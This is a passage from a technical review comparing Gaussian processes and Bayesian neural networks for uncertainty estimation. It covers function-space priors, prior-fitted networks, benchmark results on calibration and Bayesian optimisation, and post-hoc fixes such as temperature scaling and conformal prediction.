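| FSP-Laplace | GP | 0.28 | 0.017 |
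| Regularised KL | GP | −6.6 | 0.021 |
| fBNN | GP | −35.3 | 0.018 |
| Rudner and colleagues' method | Weights | −22.7 | 0.034 |
| Linearised Laplace | Weights | −126,845 | 0.032 |

The four methods with a GP prior had the smallest errors. The fBNN's error was close to FSP-Laplace's, but its log-likelihood was far lower because it strongly underestimated the variance. The same kernel can therefore give very different error bars depending on the approximation. The exact GP had the lowest error, and with 20 observations it takes almost no computation.

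In Bayesian optimisation on low-dimensional problems, FSP-Laplace found good inputs faster than the ordinary Laplace approximation and did about as well as a GP. On higher-dimensional problems, all three methods performed similarly. Cinquin and colleagues expect FSP-Laplace to work best where people can express their knowledge as a kernel, and they say it is unclear how to find good function-space priors for images.

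### Choosing the context points

All these methods except GWI-net can follow the prior away from the training data only at the inputs the user samples, called context points. In one or two dimensions, a few dozen random points cover the region of interest. Random images with 784 pixels cover almost none of the input space, so researchers often take context points from another dataset. For FashionMNIST, they use KMNIST, a collection of handwritten Japanese characters, and for CIFAR-10, they use CIFAR-100 photographs.

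This choice strongly affects how well a model recognises unfamiliar images. The row for Rudner and colleagues gives a score for how well uncertainty ranks unfamiliar images above familiar ones, while the other rows give the accuracy of a single threshold. The last column gives the score for a network without a function-space prior.

| Method and training data | Random context images | Context images from a related dataset | Baseline |
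|---|---|---|---|
| Rudner and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.948 | 0.981 | 0.947 (ordinary training) |
| fBNN, FashionMNIST | 0.925 | 0.975 | 0.805 (mean-field) |
| Regularised KL, FashionMNIST | 0.853 | 0.997 | 0.805 (mean-field) |
| FSP-Laplace, FashionMNIST | 0.797 | 0.994 | 0.801 (Laplace) |

All four methods did very well with related context images, but two were no better than their baseline with random ones. The related images differ from the test images, so the methods did not simply memorise the answers. But training on them teaches the network to be uncertain about a particular kind of unfamiliar image, and the baselines did not have this information. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about how the methods perform when the user guesses wrong about which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

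The related images can also harm predictions on familiar data. For the regularised method on FashionMNIST, they raised the expected calibration error from 0.020 to 0.042 and lowered the log-likelihood from −0.260 to −0.294. A GP with a squared exponential kernel stays uncertain far from the data without context points.

### Weight priors that imitate a Gaussian process

Researchers can also keep the prior on the weights but choose it so that the network's functions resemble draws from a GP. Flam-Shepherd and colleagues did this in 2017, and Tran and colleagues later adjusted a weight prior to minimise the Wasserstein distance between the distribution over functions it induces and a GP. Both then ran ordinary inference over the weights, so the divergence stays finite and any existing sampler or approximation works. Pearce and colleagues instead changed the network's architecture to mirror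 particular kernels.

The architecture limits how close the match can be, and the match may not hold away from the inputs used for matching. For example, a straight-line model with independent Gaussian priors on the intercept and slope matches the variances and covariance of the squared exponential kernel at x = −1 and x = 1 when the intercept has variance 0.57 and the slope 0.43. The prior variance of f(x) is then 0.57 at x = 0 and 4.5 at x = 3, while the GP's is 1 at both inputs. A wide network is far more flexible, but it can still only approximate the GP.

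Alberts and Bilionis proposed a more direct construction, called Mercer priors, in 2025. It rests on Mercer's theorem, which writes a kernel as a sum

k(x, x′) = Σᵢ λᵢ φᵢ(x) φᵢ(x′)

where the φᵢ are fixed functions, such as waves of increasing frequency, and the λᵢ are positive numbers that shrink towards zero. A draw from the GP is a combination of the φᵢ whose coefficients are independent Gaussians with variances λᵢ. A weight prior can use this by computing the coefficients cᵢ(w) of the network's function and giving the weights a density proportional to

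exp( −½ Σᵢ cᵢ(w)² / λᵢ )

where the sum stops after finitely many terms. This needs no particular architecture and no closed-form network density. However, the density depends only on the function, so it has the difficulty described for FSP-Laplace. The probability of a function also depends on how many weight settings produce it, and the total can be infinite unless something limits the weights. Such a prior therefore approximates the GP without matching it exactly, and the posterior over the weights is as hard to compute as before.

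### Prior-fitted networks

Prior-fitted networks, introduced in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller et al., 2022), skip the posterior over weights. The user chooses a prior, such as a GP, and simulates a very large number of datasets from it. For each dataset, a transformer receives most of the observations, D, and one further input, x, and predicts a distribution q for the output at x. Training minimises the average of −log q(y | x, D), where y is the simulated output at x.

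This loss leads to Bayesian predictions. Averaged over the simulations, it equals a constant plus the average of

KL( p(y | x, D) ‖ q(y | x, D) )

where p(y | x, D) is the exact posterior prediction under the chosen prior. The divergence is smallest when q equals p. In the two-point GP example, the exact prediction for a new measurement at x = 0 has variance 0.37. A network that gave the right mean but a variance of 0.20 would lose about 0.12 on average, so training pushes it towards the wider interval. The comparison concerns one output at a time, which avoids the infinite divergence between whole functions.

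Once trained, the network takes a real dataset and returns predictions in a single run, with no further fitting. Müller and colleagues found that it could imitate GPs almost perfectly and was over 200 times faster than existing methods in several settings where exact inference is impossible.

The best-known use is TabPFN, which makes predictions from tables of data. Its training datasets come from randomly generated causal models instead of a GP. The version Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025 handled tables with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. In 2.8 seconds, it outperformed an ensemble of the strongest classification methods that had been tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns.

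If training reached the exact minimum, the average-coverage proof would apply to datasets drawn from the simulator. Coverage on real datasets, which do not come from the simulator, depends on how well the simulations resemble them, much as a GP's coverage depends on its kernel. The network has learned only to approximate the calculation, so unlike a GP it can also fail on a dataset that differs from those it was trained on. A standard prior-fitted network also predicts each output separately, so it does not provide the joint draws of whole functions that some Bayesian optimisation methods need.

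## Head-to-head comparisons on benchmarks and decisions

Many of the trials in the previous section were run by researchers who had invented one of the methods being tested. Comparisons across model families give a broader picture, although the best method usually differs from one comparison to the next. One of the most informative comparisons uses the same prior for a network and a GP.

### The same prior with and without averaging

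Ordinary networks are often badly calibrated. The cause could be the functions that their architecture favours, or the training, which produces a single function instead of an average over many. *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested this by comparing trained networks with the infinite-width GPs of the same architectures.

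Each GP produced ten function values per image, one for each class. As in an ordinary classifier, the softmax function turned these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The posterior has no closed form with this likelihood, so Adlam and colleagues sampled from it. They trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on clean photographs, photographs with artificial fog, and images from none of the ten classes, for which lower confidence is better.

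| Test images and measure | Fully connected network | Matching GP | Convolutional network | Matching GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 48.7% | 51.8% | 57.6% | 60.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ECE | 0.209 | 0.072 | 0.283 | 0.031 |
| Heaviest fog, accuracy | 24.1% | 25.1% | 28.7% | 28.9% |
| Heaviest fog, ECE | 0.279 | 0.057 | 0.420 | 0.134 |
| House numbers, average confidence | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
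| CIFAR-100, average confidence | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

The GP did better in every row. On clean photographs, the convolutional network's average negative log-likelihood was 2.18, and the matching GP's was 1.12. A classifier that gives every class a 10% chance scores 2.30. The network was right more than half the time, but it scored only slightly better than that classifier because of its confident mistakes.

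The tuning favoured the GP. Adlam and colleagues searched for the best kernel settings over 250 trials and reused them for the network, tuning only extra choices such as its width and training time. When they tuned everything for the network, its accuracy improved but its calibration stayed broadly similar. They conclude that training to a single setting of the weights is partly responsible for the poor calibration. But the GP also has infinite width, so this comparison cannot separate the effect of averaging from that of width. All four models are also weak classifiers compared with the ResNet-20 that Izmailov and colleagues sampled, which reached about 90% accuracy.

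### Small regression datasets

Adlam and colleagues also ran exact GP regression on eight standard datasets with 20 random splits each. They took the dropout and ensemble results from earlier papers. Each cell gives root mean squared error, then average negative log-likelihood, and lower is better for both.

| Dataset (observations) | Dropout | Deep ensemble | GP, squared exponential | Infinite-width GP |
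|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (1,030) | 4.82, 2.93 | 6.03, 3.06 | 5.63, 3.52 | 5.25, 3.19 |
| Energy (768) | 0.54, 1.21 | 2.09, 1.38 | 0.50, 0.78 | 0.57, 1.01 |
| Power plant (9,568) | 4.01, 2.80 | 4.11, 2.79 | 3.82, 2.94 | 3.61, 2.77 |
| Red wine (1,588) | 0.62, 0.93 | 0.64, 0.94 | 0.64, −0.78 | 0.57, −0.98 |
| Yacht (308) | 0.67, 1.25 | 1.58, 1.18 | 0.60, 0.49 | 0.41, 1.07 |

One of the two GPs had the best log-likelihood on five of the eight datasets. Dropout was best on two, and a variational network with correlated weights was best on one. On the yacht data, the infinite-width GP had a smaller error than the GP with a squared exponential kernel but a much worse log-likelihood, so its predicted spread must have been worse.

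The GP's strong result on the wine data may come from repeated wines. A Gaussian forecast with a constant spread and a typical error of 0.64 cannot score better than about 0.97, which is roughly what dropout and the ensemble achieved. To reach −0.78, the GP must have predicted some wines almost exactly and with great confidence. Most likely, some test wines have exact copies in the training set, which a GP can use directly. Its score is then weak evidence of how it would do on new wines.

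The results fit a rule of thumb in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), which favours GPs when an expensive simulator supplies up to about 1,000 observations. With more data, it recommends dropout or ensembles before a GP with inducing points. The 1,000-observation threshold is well below the practical limit for exact GPs.

### Known probabilities and distant inputs

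Real test sets contain outcomes but not the true probabilities, so Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, generated their own data. Each input is a point in a plane, and its distance from the origin follows a different gamma distribution for each of two classes, so a formula gives the true probability of each class at every point. They compared GP classification and a Dirichlet process mixture, another Bayesian model without a fixed number of parameters, with four neural methods: an ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, dropout, and evidential deep learning, which trains one network to output its own uncertainty.

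All six methods were fairly well calibrated where training data were plentiful, and their probabilities moved closer to the true ones as the training set grew from 250 to 10,000 points. GP classification scored relatively well on the dataset whose true probabilities suited its prior and relatively badly on the other, so it had no general advantage in this comparison.

At 130 test points between 700 and 1,000 units from the origin, far beyond any training data, the neural methods gave class 2 a probability close to 1, with almost no uncertainty. The only exception was evidential deep learning on one dataset, where it gave noisy values around 0.9. The GP gave about 0.5 with high uncertainty on both datasets.

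According to the formula, the true probability of class 2 in one dataset is above 99.9% at such distances, so the networks' confident predictions were right. In the other, it peaks at 81% when r = 30, falls to 55% at r = 60 and is practically zero at r = 700, so the networks' equally confident predictions were almost certainly wrong. A training set of 10,000 points contains on average less than one point beyond r = 60, so the data could hardly have revealed this reversal. The GP's probability of 0.5 was not calibrated in either dataset, but in both it showed the user that the prediction was uncertain.

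A ReLU network becomes a linear function of its input far from the data. Its score for one class then grows without limit along most directions, and the probability approaches 0 or 1. If every network in an ensemble favours the same class, the spread of their predictions vanishes. Grefsrud and colleagues searched over network sizes, learning rates and other settings, and found that the settings that avoided extreme probabilities also fitted the familiar data poorly.

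The GP was flawed too, in that its uncertainty at the distant points fell as the training set grew, even though none of the new data lay near them. This happened because the kernel's fitted overall variance shrank, which lowered the prior variance everywhere. The test did not include a network with weights sampled by HMC, so it supports conclusions about common approximations but not about exact inference in networks.

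### Choosing the next experiment

Bayesian optimisation tests uncertainty through decisions. The user wants to find the input with the highest output, and each measurement is expensive. After every measurement, the model gives each candidate input a mean m and a standard deviation s. A common rule is to measure the candidate with the largest expected improvement on the best output b so far:

EI = (m − b) Φ(z) + s φ(z), with z = (m − b)/s

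where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and density of a standard Gaussian. Suppose that a candidate near the current best has mean b and standard deviation 0.1, while an unexplored one has mean b − 0.5 and standard deviation 1. Their expected improvements are 0.04 and 0.20, so the rule explores. If the model is overconfident and gives the unexplored candidate a standard deviation of 0.2, its expected improvement falls to 0.0004, and the search stays where it is.

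Li, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization*, compared seven surrogate models: a standard GP with a Matérn kernel, a network sampled with HMC, a network sampled with a minibatch version of HMC, an ensemble of five networks, a linearised Laplace approximation, deep kernel learning and an infinite-width GP. The finite networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. Li and colleagues ran most problems ten times from different starting points.

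| Problem | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hartmann test function | 6 | GP slightly ahead of HMC |
| Ackley test function | 10 | HMC ahead of GP |
| Controller for a lunar lander | 12 | GP best |
| Pest control | 25, all categorical | Networks well ahead of GP |
| Coverage of 15 cell towers | 30 | GP best |
| High-dimensional polynomial, random network and network-training problems | Many more | Infinite-width GP best, standard GP poor |

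HMC was generally the best inference method for finite networks. Ensembles did surprisingly badly, and on several test functions they stopped improving well below the best value other models found. They did much better when Li and colleagues allowed many more measurements, which suggests the small datasets were the problem. Deep kernel learning was often competitive, even though it treats the network's weights as known.

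Li and colleagues then built hybrids that combined one model's mean with another's uncertainty. The HMC network and the infinite-width GP often had better means than the standard GP, while the standard GP had better uncertainty. A network can therefore outperform a standard GP at optimisation because its mean is better, so its success is not evidence of better uncertainty.

#### Why the number of inputs matters

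The high-dimensional results only partly support the claim that GPs with distance-based kernels fail when there are many inputs, because some of the failure comes from the settings. Li and colleagues scaled every input to lie between 0 and 1 and gave the GP's length-scale a prior with mean 0.5. The typical distance between two random points in d dimensions is √(d/6), which is 1 for six inputs and 4.1 for a hundred. With a length-scale of 0.5, the Matérn correlation at that distance is 0.14 in six dimensions and about 0.000002 in a hundred, so in a hundred dimensions each observation carries almost no information about the rest of the space.

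Multiplying the length-scale by the square root of the number of input dimensions keeps the typical correlation constant as the dimension grows. In *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions*, Hvarfner, Hellsten and Nardi (2024) scaled the length-scale prior with the dimension and found that standard GPs clearly beat the leading specialised methods on several real problems. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) explains why fitting the length-scale does not repair a bad starting value. If every correlation is practically zero, a small change in the length-scale leaves them all at zero, so the marginal likelihood is flat and the optimiser has no gradient to follow.

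*Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) starts from these better settings and argues for changing another default, using a single shared length-scale instead of fitting one for every input. With 100 inputs and a few dozen measurements, the default requires fitting more length-scales than there are observations.

These findings weaken the case that high-dimensional problems call for neural networks. The infinite-width GP did well partly because it has no length-scale that could be set badly. One of the high-dimensional test functions was also a random draw from a neural network, which favors models with a network's prior. A fair test would compare the infinite-width GP with a standard GP whose length-scale grows with the dimension.

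### Larger networks and realistic changes in the data

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested approximate Bayesian methods on WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that arise in practice, such as animal photographs taken by cameras in new locations. The study used six datasets and started from pretrained networks on five of them. The methods included dropout, mean-field inference, Laplace approximations, SWAG, SNGP and deep ensembles, as well as ensembles of the individual Bayesian approximations.

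They removed the absolute value from the ECE formula to see the direction of miscalibration. A negative result then means the model is mostly overconfident, and a positive one means it is mostly underconfident.

On the image classifiers, ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than single networks by a wide margin. Replacing each ordinary network in the ensemble with a Bayesian approximation helped only a little more. Ensembles mainly lowered confidence, so where single networks were already fairly well calibrated, averaging them tended to make the predictions underconfident.

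For the two text datasets, Seligmann and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict the toxicity of comments and the star ratings of product reviews. Ensembles brought no benefit on either dataset. Mean-field inference over the last layers was the most accurate method but was no better calibrated than ordinary training. SWAG was the least confident method, which helped on the comments but made it underconfident on the reviews.

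Seligmann and colleagues suspect that all members of a text ensemble end up at the same posterior peak because they start from the same pretrained weights. But the image ensembles improved even though they also started from shared weights. DistilBERT was the only language model they tested, so the result may not hold for others, especially today's far larger ones.

*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026), a doctoral thesis that proposes a new approximate posterior, says that at scale Bayesian deep learning "over-promises but under-delivers" and generally lags behind ordinary deep learning. It attributes this to a trade-off in which a rich distribution over the weights takes too much computation, while a very simple one has little advantage over a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg are more optimistic about methods that need little computation. In their survey,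 some methods that use one pass through one network and measure how far an input lies from the training data match the best methods at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Their ratings are qualitative, and the same methods do not necessarily lead on calibration.

### Why the rankings disagree

#### Noise and binning in calibration error

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a nonzero measured ECE, because the accuracy in each bin fluctuates by chance. Suppose such a model makes 1,000 predictions, all with about 80% confidence. The expected ECE is about 0.03 with 10 equally sized bins and about 0.10 with 100. With 10,000 predictions and 10 bins, it falls to 0.01. Small differences in ECE between models can therefore be noise, and results from papers that use different bins are not comparable.

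Haußmann and colleagues measured ECE and the Brier score on a two-dimensional classification problem with 1,000 test points and ten random seeds. ECE varied much more, relative to its size, than the Brier score, which needs no bins. Grefsrud and colleagues also found that their calibration measures were noisy and did not always rank the six methods in the same order, even with 10,000 test points and known probabilities.

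#### Low calibration error without useful predictions

Adlam and colleagues' fully connected GP had an ECE of 0.072 on clean photographs and 0.057 in heavy fog, so its calibration improved slightly while its accuracy fell from 52% to 25%. Its Brier score in the fog was 0.847, close to the 0.9 that a classifier scores by giving every class 10%. The GP's low confidence in the fog roughly matched its low accuracy, which is better than false confidence but of little practical use.

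The choice of score can also change which method wins. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) compares a deep ensemble with a Bayesian network that breaks a function into parts, each depending on a few inputs.

| Dataset and model | Root mean squared error | CRPS | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, Bayesian network | 2.053 | 1.372 | 2.260 |
| Abalone, deep ensemble | 2.121 | 1.498 | 2.036 |
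| Car fuel economy, Bayesian network | 2.386 | 1.510 | 2.511 |
| Car fuel economy, deep ensemble | 2.257 | 1.481 | 2.769 |

On each dataset, one model has better error and continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), and the other has better log-likelihood. CRPS and log-likelihood are both proper scores, but log-likelihood penalizes confident wrong predictions far more heavily. The averages cover only five runs, and most of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, so neither model is clearly better.

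#### Tuning and hidden differences in design

The ensemble in that comparison had 432 possible combinations of size, architecture, learning rate, training length and weight penalty, far more than many papers give a rival method. Li and colleagues searched 200 versions of the HMC network on some problems, and choosing the best one greatly improved results on problems such as pest control. Such a search is rarely practical when every measurement is expensive.

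GPs are sensitive to these choices too. On the concrete data, Adlam and colleagues' GP had a negative log-likelihood of 3.52, while Wild and colleagues reported 3.05 for an exact GP. This 0.47 difference is larger than most gaps between model families in Adlam and colleagues' results. Part of it may come from how each group chose its kernel settings, which Adlam and colleagues picked from a coarse grid using held-out data.

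Ensembles can also differ in calibration depending on how their members are trained. *Interpolation of GEDI Biomass Estimates with Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tested two ensembles of five networks on forest biomass. The first trained its members to minimise squared error and took its uncertainty only from their disagreement, which leaves out the noise in new measurements. The second also trained each member to predict a variance, which greatly improved calibration, but its errors were still 1.76 times as large as its predicted standard deviations implied. If the errors are Gaussian, its 95% intervals contain only about 73% of outcomes. An attentive neural process, a single network that predicts new values from observations given as input, was better calibrated and took a tenth of the training time.

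The test data can mislead as well. Seligmann and colleagues ran some methods on a seventh WILDS dataset, of tissue images from different hospitals. They found that much of the drop in accuracy on the new images came from batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks. A ranking on that dataset would partly have measured which networks used batch normalisation.

#### Good scores and accurate posteriors

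A good score does not show that a method approximates the posterior well. On Haußmann and colleagues' classification problem, a network trained with mean-field inference and one sampled with HMC scored almost the same.

| Method | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.063 | 0.066 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 0.060 | 0.052 |
| Ensemble of 10 with repulsion | 0.057 | 0.041 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.049 | 0.032 |
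| HMC | 0.047 | 0.032 |

The two best methods, HMC and mean-field inference, still differed in how they classified their uncertainty. Haußmann and colleagues had removed a square from the middle of the training data. HMC cleanly separated the uncertainty due to this missing data from the uncertainty due to overlapping classes. Mean-field inference classified its uncertainty inside the empty square as noise, which implies that more data there would not help. The scores in the table do not measure this distinction, but the mistake would have led an active learner to skip the square.

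A method closer to the posterior can also score worse, as HMC itself did on corrupted images. Seligmann and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 predictions with those from the HMC samples that Izmailov and colleagues had published. Single networks with dropout or SWAG were closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was, even though ensembles did better on the WILDS image tasks. However, some researchers doubt the HMC reference because its chains do not fully agree.

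### Temperature scaling and conformal prediction

Any of these methods should beat the simplest ways of correcting a trained network. Temperature scaling divides the network's scores z by one number T before the softmax function:

p(class c) = exp(z_c / T) / Σₖ exp(z_k / T)

The user chooses T to maximise the log-likelihood on held-out data. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores 4, 1 and 0. With T = 1, the top class gets a probability of 94%, and with T = 2 it gets 74%. Changing T never reorders the classes, so accuracy stays the same. This T changes only a finished network's output, whereas the temperature of a cold posterior changes the distribution over the weights.

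Temperature scaling often works very well when the test data resemble the held-out data. Adlam and colleagues note that it is less reliable when the data change, and that earlier work found it sometimes makes calibration worse. A single T tuned on clean photographs stays the same when fog makes the network less accurate.

Combined with other methods that need little compute, it can still compete with a GP on changed data. Adlam and colleagues put different output layers on top of features from an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives medians over many kinds and intensities of image corruption on CIFAR-10.

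| Output layers | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.2% | 0.160 | 1.52 |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 0.154 | 1.41 |
| Ensemble with dropout and temperature scaling | 81.3% | 0.028 | 0.57 |
| Infinite-width GP | 81.3% | 0.025 | 0.59 |
| Infinite-width GP, 1,000 training photographs | 75.8% | 0.062 | 0.75 |

An ensemble of output layers barely improved on the ordinary version because all its members used the same features. Adding dropout and temperature scaling made it match the GP, though the table does not show how much each contributed. The GP's advantage was its calibration with little data, which was already much better than the plain ensemble's at only 1,000 training photographs.

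Conformal prediction uses held-out data to adjust a trained model's intervals, much as temperature scaling adjusts class probabilities. In Haußmann and colleagues' toy regression, it gave an ordinary network close to nominal coverage on familiar data, as the GP had already achieved. On such data, a Bayesian method therefore has to offer more than correct average coverage to justify its extra computation, such as narrower intervals, better predictions or a reliable estimate of epistemic uncertainty.
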